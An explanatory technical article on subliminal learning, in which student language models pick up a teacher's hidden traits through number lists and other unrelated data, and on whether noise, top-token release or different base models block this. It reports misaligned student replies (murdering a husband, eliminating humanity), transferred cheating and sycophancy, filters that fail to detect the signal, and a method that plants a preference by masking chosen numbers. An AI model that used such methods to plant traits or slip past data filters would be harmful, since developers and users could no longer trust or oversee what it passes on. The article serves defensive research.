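# Output Perturbation and Privacy Techniques as Barriers to Hidden Trait Transfer Between AI Models

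## How a student model picks up a trait its training data never mentions

Hidden trait transfer, also called subliminal learning, happens when a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data that the teacher produced and that has no visible connection to the trait. The trait can be as harmless as a favourite animal or as serious as a tendency to give dangerous advice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it had before this training.

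AI developers routinely train new models on the outputs of existing ones, and they often rely on filters to keep out bad behaviour. But a filter can only remove what it can detect. Other techniques don't depend on detection. Privacy researchers add random noise to results so that nobody can trace them to one person's data, and companies restrict what their models' outputs reveal so that competitors can't cheaply copy the models. Nobody designed these techniques to block hidden traits, but they obscure fine detail in a model's outputs, and that detail could plausibly carry a hidden trait.

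### Distillation, logits and labels

Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to squeeze the skill of a large network into a small, cheap one. A network that sorts images into classes first computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. A language model does the same at every position in a text, with one logit for each token (a word, a piece of a word, a number) that could come next. For a token i with logit z_i, the probability is

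p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model is continuing a list of numbers and only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At a temperature of 2 the same logits give 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and make the unlikely tokens easier to see.

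In soft-label distillation the student learns to match all these probabilities, while in hard-label distillation it receives only the token that the teacher sampled. Soft labels carry more information per example because the teacher's small probabilities show which things it treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their small network made 146 test errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a large network, which itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities on the other digits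 had carried information about 3s.

Hard labels can still reveal a trait's small effects on the teacher's probabilities, given enough samples. If a trait raises the second logit in the example above from 1 to 1.1, the token's probability rises from 24.5% to 26.4%. A soft-label student gets this shift directly. One sampled token reveals almost nothing about it, but over thousands of lists the sampled frequencies approach the probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, for unfiltered samples at temperature 1, the expected hard-label loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under these conditions, both kinds of label push the student the same way on average, but hard labels make the push noisier.

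Training starts from a set of weights called the initialization. To change a language model's behaviour, developers usually fine-tune a base model instead of starting from random weights. They take a model already trained on a huge body of text and adjust its weights with a smaller amount of further training. A teacher and a student that come from the same base model therefore share an initialization, which strongly affects whether a trait passes from one to the other.

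### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues started with a base model, GPT-4.1 in their best-known runs, and gave it a trait through either fine-tuning or a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The owl prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers gave this teacher model a few numbers and asked it to continue the list. They discarded every completion that broke a strict format and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest, without the owl prompt. They then asked the resulting student model about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

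Two later reproductions give details of the procedure. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, generated 30,000 completions per teacher and kept 10,000 after filtering. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, accepted only lists of at most ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, with no other characters. They asked each student ten questions about animals and sampled 200 answers per question.

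A control student shows how much of the change comes from the teacher's trait. It starts from the same base model and trains in the same way, but on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the version that appeared in *Nature*, reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. Li and colleagues found a larger gap with cats on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The student named cats 91.1% of the time, against 2.9% for the control and 3.1% for the untouched base model, so training on numbers alone did not increase the rate. The trait can also affect the wording of the reply, as in "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

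Misalignment transferred the same way. The teacher gave malicious answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, and the researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its lists, according to Scientific American. The student still picked up the tendency. Live Science took its headline, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from a student's reply to someone who was fed up with their husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity. Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with written-out reasoning for maths problems, keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked aligned. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

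Better filtering seems unlikely to prevent the transfer. Cloud and colleagues used language models as classifiers, showed a model the data as examples in its prompt, and read many samples themselves, but none of these methods reliably detected the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait teacher's lists from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

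The original researchers concede that a favourite animal is an easy trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested cheating, which is closer to a real worry. Its researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B, by altering its internal activity, until it cheated in a chess benchmark. They then trained a student only on the steered model's number lists, using the 32 most probable tokens at each position. The student also cheated more often, while students of the unsteered model and of models steered in random directions did not.

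In tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. It also varied by trait. Qwen students of a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Limiting the teacher to single digits instead of three-digit numbers strengthened the transfer, although the researchers expected this to weaken it.

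Training data can carry a trait even when the student trained on it doesn't show it. Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for a written prompt to explain a dataset, and it recovered prompts naming the trait even from data that had left students unchanged. When they added tokens to the student's system prompt, or fine-tuned only its embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the trait appeared in models that had seemed immune. Testing a defence on a student that would not have acquired the trait anyway therefore provides no evidence that the defence works.

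### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small image classifier, where every part can be inspected. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Their network has ten logits for the ten digits and three auxiliary logits that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the digit logits, but its auxiliary logits also change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

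The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains on images of pure noise, learning to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits. Its training includes no handwritten digits, labels or teacher digit logits. Kitkana and Arora then used the student's own digit logits to classify real test images and found 55.28% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

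Li and colleagues used twenty auxiliary outputs and a smaller network, and their student reached 75.16% accuracy. Accuracy was no better than chance when the student had a different initialization (9.52%) or when they froze its hidden layers so that only the auxiliary output layer could learn (8.37%). In this network, the knowledge of digits came through the shared hidden layers.

### Why one small step cannot lead away from the teacher

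Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student shares the teacher's initialization, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which also includes experiments on ordinary networks, gives a simplified version of the theorem that fits in a few lines.

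Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights and Δ for the change that training made to the teacher, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output moves when each weight moves a little. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that minimises half the squared difference, with learning rate η, takes the step

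δ = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from Δ. If the teacher's change affects the outputs at all (JΔ is not zero), the overlap is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. Using KL divergence instead of squared error does not change the sign. The derivation does not depend on what the inputs are about.

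Moving the student's weights closer to the teacher's also affects the student's behaviour. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, Δ. That step lowers the loss that taught the trait, and the student's step points partly in the same direction, so it lowers that loss too.

The theorem falls well short of explaining the owl result. Strictly, it does not cover a teacher that differs from its student only by a system prompt, because the two have the same weights. It applies to such a teacher only if a small change to the weights would mimic the prompt.

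It also covers only one step, while real training takes thousands. Each later step starts from different weights, with a different J, and Zhang and Chen found that transfer first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed in the trait's direction on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. When they removed this small component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a corresponding condition for many steps. The trait moves in the teacher's direction whenever the accumulated push outweighs the accumulated error, so even a tiny push can be enough if it keeps the same sign.

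The theorem does not give the size of the effect either, and ‖JΔ‖² can be tiny. In one of Zhang and Chen's tests, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student was trained to match only the teacher's digit logits on digit images. Almost none of the confusion transferred with a small convolutional network, while about 41% transferred with a narrow fully connected one, with wide variation between runs. For language models, the kind of text matters too. Li and colleagues found the cat preference in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after replies to random words and 34.3% after answers to medical questions, against a baseline of 3.2%. The medical result is still well above the baseline, and medical answers are much closer than number lists to what a company would distil.

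The theorem does not cover students with other initializations. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched", which does not rule out some transfer between different models.

### Where a defence can act

A trait passes through five places on its way to the student, and a defence can act at any of them.

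1. The teacher's training. Its developer can limit how far training moves the teacher, which limits Δ. Differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor, belongs here when the developer applies it to the teacher.
2. The teacher's released outputs. The provider can add noise to the logits, publish only the most probable tokens, or publish sampled text alone. The student then works from a damaged or partial copy of JΔ.
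3. The collected data. Whoever assembles it can filter it, rewrite it or mix in data from other teachers. Shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing, destroys the signal according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).
4. The student's training. Its developer can clip the updates, add noise to them, or penalise the student for drifting from its base model.
5. The student's starting weights. A student from a different base model no longer shares θ₀ with the teacher, and the derivation above fails at its first line.

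A company that distils its own model controls all five, but one that buys a dataset or scrapes it from the web controls only what happens once it has the data, and may not know which base model the teacher came from.

### Measuring transfer and cost

Trait transfer is one of two numbers needed to judge any of these defences. It is the rate of the trait in the student minus its rate in the control student. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, that is 91.1% minus 2.9%, or 88.2 percentage points. The share of this difference that remains under a defence shows how well the defence works. If a student names owls 60% of the time without a defence and 24% with it, and the control stays at 12%, transfer falls from 48 points to 12, so a quarter of it remains. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports its results in a similar way, as the share of "control-adjusted" transfer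 that remains after a change to the data.

The control student should train under the same defence, because a defence can change the baseline. Noise might make a student so erratic that it rarely names any animal, and the drop in its owl rate would then look like protection. Transfer can disturb a model this way even without a defence. In the animal tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, about 99% of the Qwen control's answers were valid, compared with only about half of the trait students'.

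The other number is the capability loss, which is how much useful performance the student, or the teacher's ordinary users, lose when the defence is on. This loss can't be measured with lists of random numbers, because they teach the student nothing useful. Replacing them with different random numbers would remove the owl preference without any loss. Measuring it requires a task worth distilling, such as the digit recognition of Hinton and colleagues, where the teacher cut the small network's errors from 146 to 74. A defence that removed a trait there but sent the student back to 146 errors would also remove the benefit of using a teacher.

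## What in the teacher's output carries the trait

A defence against hidden trait transfer works only if it removes whatever carries the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) identifies the carrier as the component whose removal stops the transfer while leaving intact what the student openly learns. Many features of a teacher's output correlate with its trait, and a defence could remove several of them and miss the one the student learns from. Researchers have looked for the carrier in particular tokens, number frequencies, and the network's internal activity and weights.

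### Tokens and number frequencies

Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation. In a language model, raising the probability of one token can also raise the probability of others unrelated in meaning. A teacher that loves owls would then write certain numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to write those numbers would become more likely to say "owl". Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give two reasons to doubt this. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the trait still transferred. Also, a student with a cat preference never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, though it might if training had simply made the word more likely everywhere.

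Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Everywhere else, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher write the same number, so the student can't learn from it which teacher it is copying. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, masking these tokens (leaving them out of the student's training loss) eliminates the transfer. The same paper reports that a cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable number, while an eagle preference transferred better at higher temperatures. Its researchers suspect the difference comes from how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If they are right, no single sampling temperature will suppress every trait.

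The student may be learning the trait from how often each number occurs, regardless of order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests this directly. The researchers fine-tuned small base models to prefer an animal, collected 10,000 completions from each of these teachers and counted how often each number came first. They then took completions from the untouched base model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. Across four traits, students trained on these lists still showed 40–92% of the transfer that the teacher's real lists produced in three Pythia-160M models. In four OLMo-1B models, tested only with elephants, 5–36% remained.

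Earlier tests on larger chat models gave a different result. Cloud and colleagues shuffled all the numbers of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher across its responses, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same with Qwen and Gemma. This sharply reduced transfer, even though shuffling preserves the frequency of every number. The share of the effect that number frequencies can carry also changes during a single model's pretraining. At two intermediate checkpoints of Pythia-160M, the artificial lists produced about as much dog preference as the real ones, but 62% as much at the final checkpoint. This share depended mainly on the teacher's checkpoint and hardly at all on the student's. Scrambling the order of a teacher's numbers as a defence might therefore reduce transfer from one teacher but do little against another.

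A preference can even come from numbers that no teacher wrote. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, filled almost 20,000 replies with uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on all of them and used its gradients to estimate whether training on each number in the data pushes the model towards or away from answering "elephant". Then they trained fresh copies of the original model on the same replies, but masked some of the numbers estimated to push the model away from that answer.

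The original model named the elephant as its favourite animal in 17% of answers. Masking 27% of the numbers raised this rate to 80%, and masking half of them raised it to 92%. When Long and Paulo masked numbers at random, the rate stayed between 18% and 21%. When they masked the numbers that push towards "elephant", it fell almost to zero. The method worked less evenly for other animals. The rate for cat rose from 2% to 54%, while the rate for polar bear barely changed.

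The effect is spread across many numbers rather than concentrated in a small group. When the researchers ranked the numbers by their estimated push and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they moved along it. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds and data orders. The ranking also depended on the model used for scoring. Scores from the model as released, before any training on random numbers, raised the elephant rate only to about 25–28%. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why it works. Their result suggests a risk in cleaning data, because a filter that happened to favour the right numbers could in principle give a student a preference that its teacher never had, though nobody has shown this happening by accident.

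### A direction in the network's activity

Blank and colleagues looked at what the training does inside the student. They argue that it mostly learns a steering vector, which is a fixed direction that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts the model's behaviour. They computed one for the teacher by comparing the same model under two system prompts:

v_teacher = average over x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

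Here x is a request for numbers and h is the model's internal activation just before it answers. The student's vector, v_student, is the average difference in h between the fine-tuned student and the original model, both under the neutral prompt. During training, v_student became more closely aligned with v_teacher. For a control student, the cosine similarity with v_teacher stayed at about 0.1.

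Alignment alone wouldn't show that the vector carries the trait, so Blank and colleagues also removed it and added it, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. When they kept the trait prompt but deleted v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, the resulting data had almost no effect on students. They then dropped the prompt and only added v_teacher to the original model, and this data did transfer the preference. In a finished student, resetting the activations along v_student to the original model's values removed over half of the trait. They don't claim that the vector explains everything.

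Their account explains how lists of numbers can carry a preference for cats. A steering vector for cats makes the model talk about cats more, and it also slightly shifts which numbers the model writes, in arbitrary ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the text about cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same weights can match those numbers by learning the vector, which then also affects its answers about animals.

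It also suggests why some traits fail to transfer. In Qwen, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the original model name the animal, and students didn't pick up these preferences either. Across 16 animals, steering strength and transfer strength had a correlation of 0.75. Students even learned random vectors with no recognisable effect on behaviour.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* casts some doubt on steering as a predictor. Among 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, steering strength tracked transfer closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The strength of the teacher's own preference also tracked transfer closely, and it is much easier to measure. Once the researchers accounted for that preference, steering explained only 0.3 percentage points more of the variation. These teachers all had the same trait, while Blank and colleagues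 compared different animals, so the two findings are compatible. The removal experiments don't depend on either finding.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several explanations on the same data. They prompted teachers with 30 different colours, cities, animals or trees, and measured how much each student's probability rose for all 30 possible answers. They then tested how well a measure based on each explanation matched the pattern of gains. Across twelve settings with Qwen2.5, the effects of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with the pattern at 0.35 to 0.81. The similarity between two traits' effects on the probabilities of numbers (or of other tokens) correlated at 0.28 to 0.72. Correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens were mostly close to zero. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with the steering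 vector shifting the probabilities and the student recovering the vector from those shifts. Number frequencies and steering vectors would then be parts of the same process, the first observed in the data and the second inside the network.

The same experiments show that measuring only the teacher's own trait can miss transfer. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If a test measured only "emerald", a defence could appear to block a preference that had instead shifted to a similar colour.

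### Output vocabulary and inner weights

Madl distinguishes traits that depend on the network's output vocabulary from traits that depend on its inner weights. The last layer of a language model holds one row of weights for each token. The logit of token i is the dot product of its row w_i with the hidden state h that the inner layers have computed:

z_i = w_i · h

If training changes the hidden state by Δh, the logit of token i changes by w_i · Δh, where w_i is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, so the logits of tokens with similar rows rise and fall together. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a row has dimensions, so many rows have to overlap. In Pythia, the closest neighbours of "seven" include "eight", "nine" and "six".

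To test whether a preference could transfer through these neighbours, Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour one brand name and trained students on the teachers' probabilities with that name masked from the loss, so the students never received a signal to say it. Even so, the probability they gave the name on new prompts rose to an average of 0.40 across ten brands, roughly 2,500 times its starting level. In free text, the students named the brand in reply to every neutral prompt, while the base model never did.

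Madl then removed the overlap between the brand's row and its neighbours' rows, and the probability fell to 0.0003 or less. An equally large edit in random directions left it at 0.40. When the experiment used a number word instead of a brand, also masking the word's 100 nearest neighbours cut the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while masking 100 random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. A company that deletes a competitor's name from its distillation targets may therefore still pass on a preference for that competitor.

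This carrier doesn't require much detail in the teacher's outputs. Students trained on only the teacher's most probable token at each position reached a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for students trained on all the probabilities. It also worked without a shared starting point, because models that train on similar text end up with similar neighbours for each token. When the student came from RedPajama-3B, an independently pretrained model with the same tokenizer, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student with the same base as the teacher.

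Storing the student's weights in a 16-bit format throughout training weakened the transfer, reducing the probability from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. The usual mixed-precision methods, which keep a full-precision copy of the weights, gave no protection.

The masked-brand experiment differs from the owl experiment because its teachers trained on the favoured token directly, and the brand's neighbours, some of them plainly related to it, stayed in the signal. Madl also tested favourite digits with number lists that the teacher wrote, and the probability of the masked digit rose from 0.00015 to only 0.017. Editing the output row removed this small effect too, but Madl doesn't claim that overlapping rows are the main carrier of preferences in number lists.

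Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's claim whether or not it is true, was harder to block by masking. Madl measured how much more often a model agreed with false claims after training and subtracted the same change for true claims, so that a general habit of saying "yes" would cancel out. The teacher was a version of Gemma-3-1B, and the student trained on its probabilities with "yes", "no", "right", "wrong" and similar markers masked. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Masking the neighbours of these words, which had almost eliminated the preference for a number word, only reduced this to 59%.

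To find which layers carried the sycophancy, Madl combined parts of the trained student with parts of the original model. The student's inner layers with the original output layer kept the sycophancy in full, while the original inner layers with the student's output layer showed almost none. The 16-bit format that suppressed token preferences barely affected the sycophancy. The training prompts contained factual claims, so this was not transfer through unrelated data. But sycophancy is much closer to the behaviour developers worry about than a favourite word is, and neither a word filter nor an edit to the output layer would have stopped it.

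### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Most of the language-model experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a weight matrix W₀ directly, LoRA freezes it and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes hidden trait transfer to this restriction. In its experiments with Qwen, a cat preference transferred best at rank 8 and an eagle preference at rank 64. Transfer weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. If that held generally, a company could avoid hidden traits by not using adapters.

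Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Transfer also depended on the optimizer. The preference transferred with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, although the student fitted the numbers about as well. They think that under SGD, a few adapter weights with very large gradients outweigh the small but consistent push along the steering vector.

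Other experiments contradict both restrictions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* trained Pythia-160M students with many different learning rates. SGD with LoRA transferred dog and lion preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, a variant of Adam, but needed a learning rate several hundred times larger. When all the weights were trained, SGD still transferred the preferences, though more weakly, while AdamW failed at all eight learning rates tested. The students trained for 20 epochs and became worse at ordinary text, so these were hardly realistic distillation runs.

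The paper also cites a separate test in which training all the weights failed to transfer the trait with 10,000 examples but succeeded with far more data. It cites Morgulis and Hewitt, who got transfer without adapters when they used a steering vector to give the teacher its bias. The digit classifiers have no adapters.

LoRA therefore seems to make transfer easier without being necessary for it. Avoiding adapters might reduce transfer when the dataset is small, but this protection could disappear in real distillation, which often uses far more than 10,000 examples.

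The strongest evidence that transfer is fragile comes from changing the student's system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a Qwen student that trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Anyone testing a defence should question the student under its training prompt, because a different prompt could hide the trait and make a useless defence look successful.

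### How the experiment determines the carrier

Madl changed the carrier within a single pretrained model. When the student learned a token preference through the ordinary output vocabulary, the preference transferred whether or not the student shared the teacher's base. Madl then attached a fixed random output layer and trained the student to match only that layer's outputs. With all sixteen random layers tested, the student that shared the teacher's base picked up more of the preference than the student with the other base. The effect was small, with average probabilities of 0.048 for the shared base and 0.016 for the other.

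The trait therefore has several possible carriers, and which one is active depends on the model, the kind of trait and the signal the student trains on. Madl also treats the competing explanations as descriptions of different carriers. The existence of several carriers helps explain why number frequencies are enough to carry the trait in Pythia but not in GPT-4.1 nano. The table shows what each carrier would mean for three defences. All the entries about noise are inferences, and so are the other entries unless they mention an observed result.

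| Carrier | Random noise on the teacher's outputs | Showing only the most probable tokens | Student from a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number frequencies | Weakens transfer, but the noise averages out over enough samples | Little protection if the favoured numbers remain visible | Weakens transfer, because the influential numbers differ between models |
| Divergence tokens | Protects only if it often changes the teacher's choice at these positions | Little protection, because the top choice itself differs there | Unclear |
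| Steering vector | Weakens transfer, but a consistent push can build up over many examples | Depends on how much of the shift falls on the visible tokens | Prevents most transfer, because the effect on numbers is specific to the model |
| Output vocabulary | Weakens transfer, but many neighbouring tokens carry the same signal | Transfer survived with only the top token | Transfer survived in an independently pretrained model |
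| Inner weights | Weakens transfer, but a consistent push can build up over many examples | Unclear for sycophancy | Prevented transfer in the digit classifier; unclear for sycophancy |

Some results conflict with the more optimistic entries. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that animal preferences can pass between models with different initializations, and that showing the student fewer of the teacher's tokens can increase transfer.

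## Adding noise to the teacher's outputs or weights

Adding random noise to a teacher's outputs can hide a trait in a small dataset, but a large dataset can still reveal it. Over many examples, the random errors cancel out, leaving any consistent shift that the trait causes in the outputs.

Logit noise is the simplest version. At each position in the text, the provider draws a random number ε_i for every token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's logit:

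z̃_i = z_i + ε_i

The random numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Softmax then turns the noisy logits into probabilities, and the student trains on either those probabilities or tokens sampled from them.

Adding random numbers of +0.5, −0.8 and +0.3 to the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example would change the probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 82.6%, 8.3% and 9.1%. Nobody could spot a trait's shift of about two percentage points in a single output this noisy.

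If the teacher samples its text from the noisy probabilities, each badly chosen token becomes part of the context for later tokens, so errors build up. A provider can avoid this by sampling the text from the clean logits and adding noise only to the probabilities it releases.

### Fresh noise, fixed noise and temperature

If the provider draws fresh noise for every answer, a developer training a student can send the same prompt many times and average the answers to reduce the noise. To prevent this, the provider can fix the noise for each query, for example by computing it from the text of the prompt. Repeating a prompt then reveals nothing new. But different prompts still get independent noise, so averaging across many prompts can still reveal a trait that shifts their logits in the same way.

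Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that evaluations of a distillation defence should specify the attacker's query budget, data budget and way of using the interface. In their case study of one defence, how effective it appeared depended on these assumptions.

Raising the sampling temperature T rescales the logits without adding noise. If the provider releases all the probabilities, anyone who knows T can recover the original distribution by multiplying the log-probabilities by T and renormalising. Temperature can act as a defence only when the student sees sampled text.

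Sampling text from a softmax is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit and picking the largest. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 at temperature 1 and 1.28 × T at temperature T. The students in the original owl experiment therefore acquired their preference despite noise of about this size.

Adding Gaussian noise with s = 1 before sampling would raise the total standard deviation only from 1.28 to √(1.28² + 1²) = 1.63. This roughly suggests that a student would need about 1.6 times as many samples to detect the trait equally clearly.

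### Why independent noise averages out

Suppose a trait raises one token's logit by d at every position, compared with the same teacher without the trait. With noise, the difference at position n is

x_n = d + ε_n

The average over N positions is d plus the average of N random errors. Variances of independent errors add up, so their sum has variance N × s² and their average has variance s² / N. The standard deviation of the average is therefore s / √N, and the trait stands out from the noise by

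d / (s / √N) = d√N / s

With a shift of d = 0.02 and noise of s = 1, the ratio over 1,000 positions is 0.02 × 31.6 / 1 = 0.63, so the shift is smaller than the typical error. Over 100,000 positions, the ratio is 0.02 × 316 / 1 = 6.3, and the shift is clear. A typical experiment with 10,000 lists of up to ten numbers has close to 100,000 positions.

To bring the ratio back down to 1 at the larger size, the provider would need s = 0.02 × 316 = 6.3. Noise this strong would ruin ordinary text. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token with the largest noise draw at each position would gain about 28 logits, which multiplies its odds by more than a trillion. Even with only two tokens to choose from, a token that was about 150 times as likely as the other before the noise (a lead of 5 logits) would end up with the lower logit 29% of the time.

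The required noise also grows with the dataset. With 500,000 lists of ten numbers, hiding the same shift would take s = 45.

This calculation covers a single token, but a trait usually shifts many at once. If it moved 1,000 number tokens by 0.02 each, some up and some down, the pattern would have size 0.02 × √1,000 = 0.63. Someone who knew the pattern could detect it with a ratio of 20 after only 1,000 positions at s = 1. The student isn't given the pattern, but if it shares the teacher's starting weights, its own updates may tend toward similar patterns. The provider might then need more noise than the single-token formula gives.

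Strong noise may also damage the skills the student is meant to learn before it hides the trait. The trait's shift can recur at 100,000 positions, while a particular step in a maths solution may appear once. With s = 6.3, a lead of 5 logits seen once has a ratio of 0.8, slightly worse than the trait's. Skills that recur across many examples would survive better. For the same reason, noise that defeats a membership-inference attack, which tries to determine whether one example was in a model's training data, does not necessarily hide a trait that affects every output. These are inferences from the formula, not experimental results.

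### What softmax changes

The averaging argument is exact for a student trained on the logits with squared error. If f is the student's logit, its expected loss is

E[(f − z − ε)²] = (f − z)² + s²

The noise adds a constant to the loss but doesn't change which f minimizes it. With enough data, the student therefore learns the teacher's true logit, including the shift caused by the trait.

A student trained on noisy probabilities learns their average, which is generally flatter than the teacher's true probabilities. More training data does not remove this bias. Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 88%. With noise of s = 1, its average probability is about 82%, and with s = 6.3 it is about 59%.

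The trait's shift remains after the flattening, however. Without noise, raising the first logit by 0.02 increases the probability by 0.21 percentage points. With s = 1, it increases the average probability by 0.23 points, and with s = 6.3, by 0.09 points. Flattening can make the student less confident in the right answers without changing the direction of the trait's shift.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the averaging argument on real language models, with sampling randomness as the noise. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B teachers an animal preference by adding a known steering vector to their internal activity. They froze the weights of the student, which was the same model as the teacher, and trained only a new vector on the teacher's number lists. They could then directly measure how closely the two vectors matched.

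Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while those trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. The few hundred lists therefore contained enough information about the trait, and the larger datasets mainly helped by averaging out the sampling noise. Drawing many answers to a fixed pool of 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. If the teacher's noise were fixed for each query, repeating a prompt would no longer help, but adding new prompts still would.

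Their analysis also refines the simple formula. The averaged sampling error has a covariance of about F / N, where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly changing the student's vector in each direction affects its predictions about numbers. In a direction where F has eigenvalue λ and the trait's vector has a component of size δ, the trait eventually stands out from the sampling error by a factor of about δ√(Nλ). This factor still grows with the square root of N, but parts of the trait that barely affect the numbers need far more data to stand out.

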